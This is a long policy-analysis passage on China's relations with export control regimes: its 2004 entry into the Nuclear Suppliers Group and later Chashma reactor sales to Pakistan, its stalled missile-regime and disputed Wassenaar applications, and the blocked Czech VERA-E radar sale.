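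The members met in Göteborg, Sweden, on 27 and 28 May and approved all four applicants. China became a full member on 10 June, after exchanging letters in which it reaffirmed that it would follow the rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Pass on U.S. Proposals*.

### Why China joined

Ackerman also asked what China would get out of membership. Wolf said that he could not testify for China, and no Chinese document from the time establishes its motives. They have to be inferred from China's actions, their timing, and what joining required of it.

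China's acceptance of the NPT partly explains its entry into the NSG. Medeiros found that the more specifically a treaty demanded export controls, the more readily China adopted them. The Zangger Committee fits this pattern well because it only interprets the NPT, but the NSG fits less well because its members must insist on full-scope safeguards, which the treaty does not require. A treaty was also not enough to bring China into the Australia Group, the export control regime for chemical weapons, which it stayed out of after ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Zhao reports that China's chief arms control official, Sha Zukang, complained in 2000 that the group's controls conflicted with the convention and undermined its authority.

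China's status as a nuclear-weapon state probably mattered more to its entry into the NSG than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's export rules did. The NSG's full-scope safeguards rule does not apply to purchases by the five nuclear-weapon states, so China could demand that its customers open every nuclear site to inspection without having to do the same itself. The Australia Group offered no comparable privilege.

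China also wanted foreign nuclear technology. This explains much of what it did in 1997, when the United States had made its nuclear exports conditional on Chinese reforms, but it is a weaker explanation for 2004. China had already met the American request by joining the Zangger Committee, and in September 2003 the two governments agreed on a system of assurances for nuclear technology transfers. China could therefore expect to buy reactors whether or not it joined the NSG. Wolf said that China was looking for foreign reactors, but he denied that American hopes of selling them had influenced the decision to support its application.

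As a seller, China had reasons both to wait and to join. It had passed over the NSG while it was building Chashma-1, and its officials asked repeatedly about the exemption for existing contracts before they applied. The second reactor deal came in the interval between the application and admission. This sequence suggests that China wanted to be sure of its business with Pakistan first. (The contract's date is unclear: the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan* puts it in 2000, not 2004, but either date was early enough for the exemption.)

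Membership would also give China a say in the rules for its competitors. Wolf thought the most important benefit for China was a place in the main body that sets rules for nuclear trade. At the Göteborg meeting, for instance, the members discussed but could not agree on an American proposal to stop selling equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel to countries that did not already have such plants. The United States had told China that it expected Chinese support for the proposal, but as a member China could vote as it liked.

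American support made admission much easier. The United States had suggested NSG membership to China in 1995, and the group had included China in its official outreach since 1997. Nobody had pursued Chinese membership of Wassenaar as persistently. American support may not have been essential, since Wolf told the committee that the other members would probably have accepted China even if Washington had stayed neutral. But under the consensus rule, an American objection would have blocked China's admission. China's application to the missile regime in the same year failed.

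Finally, China wanted to look responsible. Medeiros writes that in the late 1990s its leaders began to see how much its reputation as a supplier of dangerous technology was hurting it. Zhao thinks a rising China needed to be seen as a responsible power. When the members approved the application, Zhang Huazhu, a Chinese vice minister, said that it "contributes tremendously to the international non-proliferation effort" (The Himalayan Times, *China joins nuclear suppliers' group*, 2004).

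Such a motive is hard to test, because a government can describe almost any decision as responsible. But it accounts for why China's efforts extended beyond nuclear exports. In December 2003 China published a white paper on non-proliferation that covered nuclear, chemical, biological and missile exports, and in 2004 it held talks with the missile regime, the Australia Group and Wassenaar. A country interested only in reactors would have had no reason to approach all of them within a few months.

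China's general wish for acceptance may explain why it approached all the export control regimes, but its bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group succeeded because membership required few concessions. China had already adopted the group's control lists, was exempt as a buyer from its strictest rule, and could still finish the Chashma-2 reactor in Pakistan. The main thing it gave up was the right to sell Pakistan more reactors.

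### The reactors after Chashma-2

In March 2010 Mark Hibbs, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, saw two new reactors for Chashma, Pakistan, on a list of construction projects that China's main nuclear company displayed at an industry exhibition in Beijing. Pakistani officials had talked about such a deal, and the list appeared to confirm it from the Chinese side.

People present at China's admission in 2004 told Hibbs (2011, *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*) that China had given the members a list of the goods it was still committed to export to Pakistan, and had said it did not intend to sell Pakistan any power reactors beyond Chashma-1 and Chashma-2. In *China, Pakistan Set Reactor Deal*, Horner reports a similar account from a US official, who said that China had declared two reactors and the group had exempted two. Any more would need an exception granted by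 consensus of the members.

Beijing did not ask for an exception. The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal* reports that China based the new reactors on a contract from 2003, the year before it joined the group. When several members asked about its plans at the annual meeting in June 2010, Chinese officials gave only vague assurances that all exports would follow the guidelines. The American Foreign Policy Council, a conservative think tank in Washington, points out that a request for an exception might have failed, and that building the reactors after a refusal would have been an open breach.

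| Reactor | Agreement | Declared in 2004 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma-1 | 1990 or 1991 | Yes | Built before China joined |
| Chashma-2 | 2000 or May 2004 | Yes | Completed under the exemption |
| Chashma-3 | Main contract June 2010; China cites 2003 | No | On the grid in October 2016 |
| Chashma-4 | Main contract June 2010; China cites 2003 | No | On the grid in June 2017 |
| Chashma-5 | June 2023 | No | Under construction, due by 2030 |

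The Chinese argument is weak. If a 2003 agreement already covered Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, China had good reason to list them in 2004, when members were asking for that information. The evidence about the list comes from American officials and from people Hibbs did not name, but their accounts agree, and none of the Chinese statements in these reports explains why China left the two reactors off.

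China's better argument, which it did not need to make in public, was that the United States had persuaded the NSG in 2008 to exempt India, which also has nuclear weapons and does not allow full-scope inspections. China went along, but told the group that it favoured such an exemption on the principle of "non-discrimination". Hibbs thinks the Indian deal changed everything for China and Pakistan. The United States, France and Russia were preparing to sell reactors to India, so they were badly placed to insist that the rule was absolute. However, the members had voted for the Indian exemption, and China never sought a vote on Pakistan.

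The other 45 members had no common response in 2010, and they had no penalty to impose because the guidelines are not binding. A US official later told the Washington Free Beacon that members had discussed the subject at several annual meetings (*China, Pakistan Reach Nuke Agreement*). The sales continued, and the largest reactor in the series is the 1,200-megawatt Chashma-5. *China Constructs Nuclear Reactor in Pakistan* (Huang, 2023) notes that Beijing has long claimed its nuclear exports to Pakistan are grandfathered, an exemption that was almost twenty years old by then.

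In October 2026, Pakistan had six Chinese-supplied reactors operating at Chashma and Karachi, and Chashma-5 under construction, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan*. That is five more reactors than China is said to have declared.

The reactors at Chashma are under IAEA inspection. The agency's board unanimously approved safeguards for Chashma-5 on 4 March 2026, as Dawn reported in *IAEA's board of governors unanimously approves safeguards for Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026). Inspectors will be able to check that reactor, but the approval does not settle the NSG dispute, which is about the Pakistani facilities that remain closed to them.

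### India's application and China's present line

China has been much stricter about who may join the NSG. When India applied in 2016, with American support, China objected that India had not signed the NPT. Pakistan, which has not signed it either, applied soon afterwards. China then proposed a "two-step" approach, under which the members would first agree on a rule for all countries outside the treaty and only then consider individual applicants. Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokesperson, repeated this position in June 2017, as Business Standard reported in *China's position on India's NSG entry remains 'unchanged'*.

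The proposal ties India's chances to Pakistan's, even though it sounds neutral. Any rule broad enough to admit one would probably help the other, and many governments that want India in the group do not want Pakistan. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) published an Indian commentary that called China's appeal to the treaty the "devil quoting the scripture", given China's own record. Near the end of the Obama administration, a senior American official called China the one outlier on India's membership. Hua answered that membership was not "some kind of (a) farewell gift" for countries to give each other, according to International Business Times UK's *India's inclusion in nuclear club shall not be farewell gift*.

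China may not always have been as isolated as this suggests. In 2011 Hibbs thought that many members were unwilling to admit India without question, more than had resisted the 2008 exemption. But China could keep India out on its own. India was still seeking entry in 2026. During a visit by the Indian prime minister that year, Slovakia expressed a "constructive approach" to India's membership, India Gazette reported in *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. India had already joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, where China has no vote, in December 2017.

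The clearest benefit China has gained from its seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group is the power to block new applicants. This also shows members of the other regimes how a Chinese veto could affect their own admissions.

China still bases its official position on the NPT. In *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that strengthening the treaty should be the "goal and criterion" of the NSG's work and that China has promoted serious discussion of who may participate. China wants the group to update its guidelines and lists as technology changes while protecting peaceful nuclear trade, and it supports outreach to governments outside the group. The ministry also argues that all countries, especially developing ones, have a right to take part in making export control rules.

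These positions are in tension, because the NSG makes its rules without most developing countries, and China defends a condition that keeps some of them out. The usual response is that nearly every state has joined the NPT and any state can, so membership in the treaty is a fairer test than the preferences of a few suppliers. This argument would be more persuasive if China applied the same test to the countries it sells to.

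China also uses the NPT to criticize American policy. At the treaty's review conference in May 2026, Ambassador Shen Jian accused a few countries of double standards (Shen 2026, *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*). One of his complaints was about AUKUS, under which the United States and Britain are to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. AUKUS involves transferring reactors and weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons, which China considers contrary to the purpose of the NPT.

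### Whether membership changed China's conduct

Critics of China's admission had predicted much of this. Nick Smith, a Republican on the House committee, said in 2004 that Russia had belonged to the NSG for years and still had a terrible proliferation record. Lantos had warned about follow-on contracts. By 2016 the Arms Control Association was giving China an F for its nuclear export controls, mainly because of the Pakistani reactors, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*.

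The case against membership is stronger than it appears from the number of reactors. The NPT already requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, so the NSG's full-scope rule matters mostly for the few countries outside the treaty, chiefly India, Israel and Pakistan. Of these, Pakistan was China's established customer. The rule was China's largest new obligation in 2004, but it has not stopped China from supplying Pakistan, where it was most likely to matter.

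Medeiros judged that by 2005 China had a respectable body of export control law but was poor at catching and punishing violators. It relied heavily on tips from foreign intelligence services, and officials seemed unwilling to investigate large state-owned companies. As of April 2005 the government had publicised only two cases in which it had penalised anyone.

Defenders of China's admission can point to improvement since the 1990s. A Chinese company once sold centrifuge parts to a Pakistani laboratory that was closed to inspectors, but the reactors China later supplied at Chashma are open to inspection. Wolf said in 2004 that China's nuclear cooperation with Iran had largely ended, apart from two old projects that were slowly winding down. China has also kept its nuclear control list up to date, and the latest update mentioned in these accounts was in January 2016.

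But most of these changes came before 2004. China made its commitment on uninspected facilities in 1996, and it adopted the NSG's lists and gave its undertaking on Iran in 1997 and 1998. American pressure and the prospect of nuclear trade influenced these decisions more than NSG membership, which China did not yet have. The process of bringing China into the group seems to have changed its behaviour more than membership did.

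Wolf made a modest case for membership. He expected that several dozen governments, rather than the United States alone, could press China about its exports, and that Chinese officials would regularly hear their views. Other members did press China in 2010, but its answers were poor. China has also kept claiming an exemption from the full-scope rule instead of rejecting the rule, which gives other members some grounds to object to each new sale. But their objections have not led to the cancellation of any reactor.

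## The refused missile-regime application and the disputed Wassenaar one

In 2004, the year it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime. The regime's members failed to agree on admitting China that autumn, chose not to take up the question a year later, and have not admitted it since, though they never announced a refusal. Sources disagree about whether China ever applied to Wassenaar. The missile case helps in judging that dispute because the Chinese government spoke openly about its missile-regime application, even after it stalled.

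### China's approach to the missile regime

In the early 1990s China agreed to follow the missile regime's guidelines as a non-member. Zhao attributes this to American pressure and sanctions, and notes that China kept calling the regimes discriminatory. In March 1998 President Clinton's National Security Council proposed a bargain. Victor Zaborsky, an export control researcher at the University of Georgia, described it in SpaceNews. In return for controlling its missile exports effectively, China would enter the regime, get more cooperation in space and receive a blanket waiver of the sanctions on launching American satellites with Chinese rockets.

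China did not join then, but it tightened its rules. In November 2000 it pledged not to help any country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and it defined such missiles by the regime's payload and range threshold. In August 2002 it issued missile export regulations with a control list almost identical to the regime's, according to *China's Export Controls* by the Arms Control Association.

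The regime's Polish chairman, Mariusz Handzlik, invited China to take part during his term, which ended in September 2003. That month the Chinese foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, wrote to him that China was "ready to positively consider applying" (quoted in Kerr and Boese). Handzlik said three rounds of talks in 2004 would clear up "old differences" and test Chinese controls against the regime's standards.

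The first round took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2004. According to the MTCR, its new chairman, the Argentine ambassador Carlos Sersale di Cerisano, brought 35 diplomats and experts from 15 member countries. Liu Jieyi, the head of arms control at the foreign ministry, led the Chinese side. The two sides compared Chinese law with the regime's control list and discussed the reasons for the differences. The chairman proposed a second round on how China enforced its rules, and they met again in Beijing on 1 and 2 June.

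Sources differ on when China formally applied. The day after the Beijing talks, a foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that the chairman had promised "positive consideration" of China's application, according to Rediff's *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation* (2004). The Arms Control Association dates the application to July, while Zhao dates it to September. The spokesman may have meant an application that China was still preparing. All three dates fall before the members' annual meeting in October.

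### Seoul, Madrid and after

In the weeks before that meeting, the United States imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies. It accused one, Xinshidai, of spreading missile technology and punished the other seven for unspecified deals with Iran. A Chinese spokesman called the sanctions "wrong practices" and said they would not help cooperation on non-proliferation.

The MTCR's 34 members met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October 2004, and their public statement does not mention China. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* quotes an American official who explained the omission a week later. The official said that China was "not there yet" and that the members had not reached the necessary consensus because some doubted China would live up to the regime's standards.

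Accounts differ on whether the members discussed China's application. The Asian Export Control Observer (2004), a specialist newsletter, reported that they did not address Chinese membership. But it cited the Arms Control Association's article, which reports a failure to agree, so the newsletter's account is probably a misreading. Zaborsky wrote that the members debated the application and agreed to return to it at their next annual meeting.

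At Madrid in September 2005 the members decided not to take up the question of inviting China. They were still interested in Chinese exports, since the plans for a session of enforcement experts included a special focus on the strengths and shortcomings of China's enforcement, according to a leaked US State Department cable (2005).

The United States still opposed the application when the members met again in October 2006. The Arms Control Association reported that eleven other states were waiting, seven of them already in the European Union, so failure to get into the missile regime was not in itself a sign of hostility. But the complaints about China were specific, and they continued. In a paper prepared for the members in September 2009, the State Department referred three times to a Chinese "lack of political will" to stop missile transfers, according to The Washington Times (2011).

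NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a profile that NTI had stopped updating by April 2026, describes the Chinese application as under review. After more than twenty years, being under review amounts to being refused.

### What the members held against China

The main objection was to enforcement. China's list might match the regime's, but the Arms Control Association found that Chinese officials took a very narrow view of the military uses of dual-use items when deciding on licences, especially for buyers in countries such as Iran. The Ministry of Commerce had seven employees to license all dual-use exports relevant to weapons of mass destruction and missiles, according to Zaborsky, and nobody checked where the goods were after delivery. From January 2001 to April 2005 the State Department punished foreign companies 115 times for irresponsible exports, and 80 of those cases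 involved Chinese companies.

The sanctions reflect an American view of what was irresponsible, and Chinese officials wondered whether Washington alone was keeping China out of the regime. One of them asked David Bertolotti, the French official who acted as the regime's point of contact. He replied that many members shared the American objections, according to a leaked US State Department cable, *French Position on the Joint EU-China Statement on Nonproliferation* (2005). A French delegation had already told the Chinese in January 2005 that France, Japan and several other members had serious concerns about China's export controls.

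Bertolotti was talking to an American diplomat, so he had some reason to stress how much France and the United States agreed. But France was then leading the campaign inside the European Union to lift the EU arms embargo on China, despite American efforts to keep it in place. France wanted to sell weapons to China but still did not want China in the missile regime, which is good evidence that the concern about Chinese exports was genuine and not confined to the United States.

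The Chinese official also asked whether Russia's eager support had hurt the application. Bertolotti thought it had, because most members disliked Russia's approach. He was struck by how much the official knew about the regime's private debates and suspected that someone was passing information to Beijing.

The Arms Control Association reported in 2005, after interviewing American and British officials, that Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to acknowledge China's progress. But all the other countries agreed that China had to do much more to block sensitive exports.

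Zaborsky infers from wider American policy that the United States also worried about what China would receive as a member. Members exchange sensitive information and can expect easier conditions when they buy rocket technology from one another. Technology for a Chinese space rocket might end up in a missile aimed at the United States. In June 2005 China successfully tested the JL-2, a submarine-launched missile that could reach parts of American territory from waters near the Chinese coast. However, the officials who explained the decisions of 2004 and 2005 spoke about China's exports.

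This helps explain why China was admitted to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the missile regime. To join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China mostly had to confirm controls it had already adopted, while the missile regime's members wanted it to stop sales that Chinese companies were still making.

### Five rounds of talks with Wassenaar

China opened talks with Wassenaar that same spring. The Chinese foreign ministry lists five rounds, in April 2004, May 2005, June 2006, December 2007 and November 2008. The ministry says the two sides exchanged views on controlling conventional arms and dual-use goods and learned from each other's experience.

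There seems to have been no sixth round. The Chinese government's December 2021 white paper on export controls still listed five. Contact continued at a lower level. A diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post in February 2026 that the Arrangement had kept China informed through regular briefings and conversations with its officials. Neither side has publicly explained why the formal rounds ended.

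### Did China apply?

The Chinese government described its relations with the regimes in three documents. Its defence white paper, *China's National Defense in 2004* (China Daily, 2004), appeared eight months after the first Wassenaar round. An overview by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates from May 2010, after the last round, and the export control white paper followed in 2021.

The evidence from outside China comes from the Vienna source, a leaked American report on Wassenaar's December 2008 plenary, and two studies. *Looking In and Looking Out* (Pan 2018), written for the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, examines China's non-membership. The other study is a June 2026 SIPRI backgrounder by Mark Bromley, who directs SIPRI's work on dual-use and arms trade controls, and Giovanna Maletta.

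| Source | Missile regime | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese defence white paper, 2004 | China has applied | A "dialogue mechanism" |
| Chinese foreign ministry, 2010 | China has formally applied | Contact and rounds of dialogue |
| Chinese export control white paper, 2021 | Applied in 2004; five rounds of talks about accession, among other things | Five rounds on control principles and related matters |
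| American report on the 2008 plenary | Not covered | Discusses one application, from Cyprus |
| Pan, 2018 | Not covered | China was willing to join at various times, but members did not accept it |
| Vienna source, February 2026 | Not covered | China "never actually applied" |
| SIPRI, June 2026 | Applied in the 2000s; pending | Applied in the 2000s; pending |

The Chinese documents are the strongest evidence on whether China applied to Wassenaar. They appeared over seventeen years, and each mentions an application to the missile regime but only talks with Wassenaar. Embarrassment is a poor explanation for the difference, because the government kept mentioning its missile application long after it had stalled. The 2021 paper also describes China's accession as one subject of the missile talks, but not of the Wassenaar talks.

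The American report also suggests that China had not applied. It was written for Washington in December 2008, a few weeks after the fifth round of talks with China, and classified as confidential. It describes an argument over Cyprus in some detail but does not mention a Chinese application. American diplomats might have left an application out if nobody raised it at the meeting, but they would have had every reason to report it.

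The SIPRI specialists may know of an approach that never became public, but they give no date or document for the Wassenaar application. They also write that China applied to the Australia Group, where the Chinese accounts again record only contact. They may have used "applied" loosely for all three regimes, when only the missile application was formal.

Pan's account is easier to reconcile with the others. Pan writes of "repeated failures" to obtain membership, which could describe informal soundings that the members discouraged. Pan's summary of the study does not mention a formal application.

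An application letter or a statement from the Wassenaar secretariat would settle the matter, but none of these sources cites either, and the members deliberate in confidence. China probably never applied formally. It almost certainly didn't apply before May 2010, unless its foreign ministry left a Wassenaar application out of an overview that included the missile-regime one.

China held five rounds of talks over four and a half years, so the common claim that it never sought to join Wassenaar is still misleading. Zhao describes China as willing to join both Wassenaar and the missile regime around 2004, but less keen after the mid-2000s. There is no sign that China decided never to join. The Vienna source said that members would treat a Chinese application like any other.

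### Why China stayed outside

American officials said in 2000 that China was not qualified, and Pan agrees that it could not meet the requirements. China closed some of the gaps in late 2002, when it published new regulations on conventional arms exports and a control list that included most of the items on Wassenaar's list. But the Chinese list had broader categories and vaguer definitions, which the Arms Control Association thought companies could exploit.

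Enforcement remained poor. In another leaked US State Department cable, *China's Export Controls* (2007), the American embassy in Beijing called it the weakest link in the system in January 2007. China had still publicly fined only two companies. The agency that approved arms exports was also responsible for promoting the defence industry, and a Chinese expert told the embassy that the agency took a percentage of the sales. An official at the Ministry of Commerce opposed checking on goods after delivery because he believed it would violate other countries' sovereignty.

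These were serious shortcomings in a candidate for a group that requires "fully effective" controls. They explain why members might have refused China, but not why China would not apply. It applied to the missile regime with the same export controls and worse complaints against it. The members have also applied their criteria with some flexibility. India joined Wassenaar in December 2017, although it has nuclear weapons and has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

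China may have been waiting for the missile regime to admit it before applying to Wassenaar. In 2015 the British non-governmental organisation Saferworld reported that "Chinese policy elites" thought an application unlikely until then, according to the South China Morning Post. That order would have made sense, because Wassenaar members consider a candidate's record with the other regimes. Most members of the missile regime also belong to Wassenaar, so many of the same governments would have judged China again.

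India took a similar route. According to SIPRI, it had wanted to join all four regimes at once but gave this up because each had different members and requirements. It concentrated on the missile regime, where one member at first blocked it, and joined that regime before Wassenaar. China's attempt stalled at the missile regime. However, China held three more rounds of talks with Wassenaar after the Madrid meeting, so the setback did not end its interest at once, which weakens this explanation.

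Another possible reason is that China did not want to disclose its arms sales, but this is a guess, because nobody quoted in these accounts gives it as China's reason. As a member, China would have to report its arms deliveries to Pakistan and other non-members, and India would now be among the governments reading the reports. In 2007 the Ministry of Commerce was secretive even about how many export licence applications it reviewed, telling the American embassy only that there were more than 1,000 a year. However, the reports to members are confidential and cover sales that have already happened, and Russia, another large arms exporter, has accepted the duty to report since 1996.

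Pan found that China also saw less to gain from joining as its own industry developed. China has already copied entries from the public control lists into its own law, including some for drones, and joining would not oblige anyone to sell to it. This explanation fits the period after 2008 better than 2004, when China was further behind and access to foreign technology mattered more.

Many in China also see the Arrangement as a Western tool, and the South China Morning Post reports that China views it as "hostile and humiliating". Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because China made similar complaints about the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime before asking to join them. The distrust probably became more important after the missile application failed and the United States began to restrict sales of advanced chips.

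The evidence suggests that China's reasons for staying outside the Arrangement changed. Until about 2008 it was interested in joining but had little prospect of being admitted. After that, it had less to gain from asking.

### What membership has done for Russia

Russia belongs to Wassenaar, the missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its experience is a test of what China missed.

Wassenaar membership has not protected Russia's access to technology. According to a 2024 Carnegie Endowment report cited by the South China Morning Post, members that want to restrict dual-use sales to Russia have to justify this by other means because Russia is also a member. Even so, since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union and other governments have used sanctions to keep their goods out of Russian weapons.

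Membership also did not let Russia stop sales it disliked. At the December 2008 plenary, four months after its war with Georgia, Russia complained that the United States, Poland, Ukraine and the Czech Republic had increased their arms sales to Georgia despite several Russian warnings. It was especially angry about Polish shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which it believed contained Russian parts. Russia said Poland had not answered its questions. Poland told the meeting that the missiles were entirely of Polish design and that it did not need to consult anyone.

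Russia wanted a permanent agenda item and a working group on arms in conflict zones. The United States privately persuaded it to accept a general discussion in which an existing group would consider destabilising accumulations. The American report notes approvingly that members had decided not to respond to Russian provocations.

If China had been a member, it would presumably have wanted to bring up arms sales to Taiwan. Russia's experience suggests that the other members would have discussed the sales but done little else about them.

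Russia can veto changes to the control lists and has used this power to block new entries, but members can still adopt controls outside Wassenaar. SIPRI points out that members discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing there, failed to agree on several major additions, and then adopted controls on these technologies nationally or through the European Union. A Chinese veto could have kept the same items off the common list, but other members could still have controlled them.

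Russia is an extreme case, because it invaded a fellow member. In calmer times, China might have gained more from a seat. It would have seen notices of sales that other members had refused to non-members, heard early about proposed controls, and been able to argue over technical thresholds before governments wrote them into law. It could also have kept India out, or demanded something in return for letting it in. But membership has never guaranteed access to foreign technology.

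### Proposals to let China in

Outsiders have argued for years that the regimes would work better if China were a member. Zaborsky wrote in 2005 that excluding an active maker and exporter of missile technology was counterproductive. He suggested that China should publish the penalties it imposed on companies, and that the United States should offer equipment and training for Chinese customs officers. He also pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had no cause for regret after sixteen months of Chinese membership. China's later sale of reactors to Pakistan has greatly weakened that argument.

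Pan argues that China's absence makes Wassenaar less effective because China is now a major source of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Members also stand to gain from Chinese cooperation, because their exporters lose business when Chinese companies can sell controlled items without a comparable licence.

The newest proposal came in June 2026, when SIPRI suggested that regime members try to include China further, for example by reviewing its "pending applications" to the missile regime, the Australia Group and Wassenaar. The proposal responds to China's own export controls, which go far beyond the lists agreed in the four regimes. Since 2023 China has required licences for many critical minerals and the technology to process them. It has used these controls to retaliate against American restrictions and tariffs and to punish Japan for remarks about Taiwan. Small steps such as reviewing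 the applications might encourage China to give up controls that exceed the common standards and, in the long run, to align its system with those of the members.

SIPRI admits that this would be highly challenging at present. China has discovered how much power its controls over minerals give it, and Wassenaar membership may be a poor exchange for that power. Joining would not require China to give it up, though, because members may control more than the common lists require. A white paper from late 2025 described the regimes favorably, but China has not publicly acknowledged how far its own controls depart from them.

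The United States would also have to agree. It has become less engaged in these groups, and in March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. According to the South China Morning Post, admission would look like a major political victory for Beijing, and the United States and Japan might strongly oppose it. Members who have watched Russia block new entries since 2022 also have little reason to give another rival the same power.

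One member's objection would be enough to keep China out of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2008 France supported Cyprus's application on behalf of the whole European Union, and Turkey was the only member against it. Greece asked the objecting state to join the others or give its reasons, but Turkey did not reply, and Cyprus stayed out. India, which China has kept out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016, could now block China in the same way.

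The missile regime's members could reconsider China's earlier application, but Wassenaar probably has no Chinese application to review. China would first have to apply, and would then need the unanimous approval of 42 governments. In Seoul, it failed to get unanimous approval from the missile regime's 34 members.

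## Two blocked sales: Czech radars and a Dutch chipmaking machine

In 2004 the Czech Republic licensed six surveillance radars for China and then revoked the licence. In 2018 the Netherlands licensed a chipmaking machine for a Chinese buyer, but a year later it let the licence expire with the machine still undelivered. Both countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and both changed course after the United States objected. The Arrangement's control list is only one of the things that could have stopped these sales, though they seem to justify its reputation in China as a blockade. The others were the exporting governments' own decisions, pressure from the United States and, for the radars, the European arms embargo of 1989.

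### Six radars for China

The Czech company ERA makes VERA-E, a system that tracks aircraft without sending out any signal. An ordinary radar transmits pulses and waits for the echo. The pulses give away the radar's position, and stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that weaken the echo. VERA-E instead picks up the pulses from an aircraft's own radar, using three receivers several dozen kilometres apart. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a pulse reaches one receiver 100 microseconds before another, the aircraft is 30 kilometres closer to the first. This places it on a known curve. The third receiver gives a second curve, and the aircraft is where the two cross.

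The system had a range of 400 to 500 kilometres in tests, according to the Army of the Czech Republic's *VERA S/M Passive Surveillance System*. VERA-E could also identify the individual radar on a particular aircraft from small peculiarities in its signal. The American government feared that China would use it to track US ships and aircraft around Taiwan, or would sell copies of it to Iran or North Korea, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China Seeks Czech Military Technology Through Europe's Backdoor*.

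VERA-E's ability to detect stealth aircraft was probably exaggerated. AFP's *US wants to intercept Czech, China radar deal* (2004) described it as an updated version of the system that Serb forces reportedly used to shoot down an American F-117 in 1999. But U.S. Embassy Prague's *Additional Technical Information on Potential Sale of Czech Passive Surveillance System* (2005) records that ERA's managers told American diplomats that VERA-E detects "nothing" if a pilot turns off the aircraft's radar. The managers had reason to be modest, because they wanted American consent to sell a weaker version to Pakistan, but this limitation follows from how the system works.

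ERA first offered VERA-E to 22 NATO countries in the late 1990s. None was interested, so ERA looked for buyers in Asia, and talks with China started in late 2003. At the beginning of 2004, the Czech Ministry of Industry and Trade licensed the export of six systems through the trading company Omnipol. Flight International valued the deal at 1.5 billion korunas, or $57 million.

The United States protested, and some Czech politicians also criticised the sale. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, raised it with the Czech foreign minister, Cyril Svoboda. On 17 May the industry ministry told AFP that it had not withdrawn the licence but discussions were continuing. The cabinet soon decided that the sale was not in the country's foreign policy interests, as Willoughby reported in *Government to halt export of radar system to China*, and asked the ministry to revoke the licence. Amnesty International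 welcomed the decision and proposed that the government's annual report on arms exports also cover rejected applications, according to Radio Prague's *Amnesty International welcomes Czech government's decision on Vera radar*.

The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' report for that year, *Výroční zpráva o kontrole exportu vojenského materiálu a ručních zbraní* (2005), lists 16 applications that officials refused on foreign policy grounds, for seven countries including Indonesia and Pakistan but not China. Accounts of the blocked radar sale differ. The Jamestown Foundation says officials refused to issue a licence in the autumn, while CzechInvest, the state investment agency, attributes the ban to the Defence Ministry. China's absence from the list and the industry ministry's statement in May both fit the revocation of an existing licence better than a refusal to issue one.

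The Jamestown Foundation also gives a different official reason, that the technology could harm the security of a NATO ally. Czech law lets officials refuse an arms export on foreign policy, trade or security grounds. The two reasons are compatible, because a sale that endangered American forces would also have been a foreign policy problem for Prague.

The United States offered some compensation. In May an unnamed source told the Czech daily Lidové noviny that the Americans wanted to buy the system, partly to make up for the lost Chinese order and partly to test their own equipment against it. Flight International reported that an American official had gone to Prague to discuss buying several before the end of the year. The United States eventually bought one, through the exporter Thomas CZ rather than Omnipol, and took possession of it in August 2005. ERA had quoted the embassy roughly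 $5 million, less than a tenth of the value of the Chinese deal. Estonia bought another, apparently with some American money. According to the Jamestown Foundation, some members of the Czech government were angry that Washington had offered so little.

### What stopped the radars

The control list played a small part in the blocked sale. Czech law requires a licence to export military goods, and its list of these goods largely corresponds to Wassenaar's Munitions List. Omnipol therefore needed a licence, which the government granted and later revoked. The list did not change in between, so it cannot explain the revocation. Press reports of the dispute do not mention the Arrangement.

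The European embargo is a more plausible reason for blocking the sale. European leaders declared it in Madrid on 27 June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, and left each member state to apply it. In the report on 2004, the Czech foreign ministry said it interpreted the embargo as ruling out exports of lethal weapons and of anything that would help build up China's military capabilities, advanced technology in particular. VERA-E was not lethal, but it was advanced technology. The timing also fits, because the Czech Republic joined the European Union on 1 May 2004, after granting the licence and before revoking it.

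But the government did not give the embargo as its reason, and the embargo did not clearly require it to stop the sale. *Western Arms Exports to China* (Bräuner, Bromley and Duchâtel, 2015), a study for SIPRI, found that the embargo lacks a clear legal basis and works mainly as a political constraint on selling complete weapon systems. European companies have kept supplying components and subsystems, and many Chinese submarines have German engines or French sonar. Czech arms manufacturers complained that companies in Britain and elsewhere had already sold China radars for fighter aircraft. France and Germany were campaigning at the time to lift the embargo.

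The Czech government also had no general objection to selling China military goods. In 2004 it granted seven arms export licences for China, worth a total of 18.9 million euros. That total must exclude the radars, which were worth about 47 million euros.

In 2003 Wassenaar's members agreed to require permission even for unlisted dual-use goods if they were for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo or a relevant regional or national one. The European embargo could bring China under this agreement. When the United States tightened its own controls on China in 2007, partly to carry out the agreement, it tried to persuade other governments to do the same. Bräuner and colleagues judge that it largely failed. The agreement made no difference to the radars, which needed a licence anyway.

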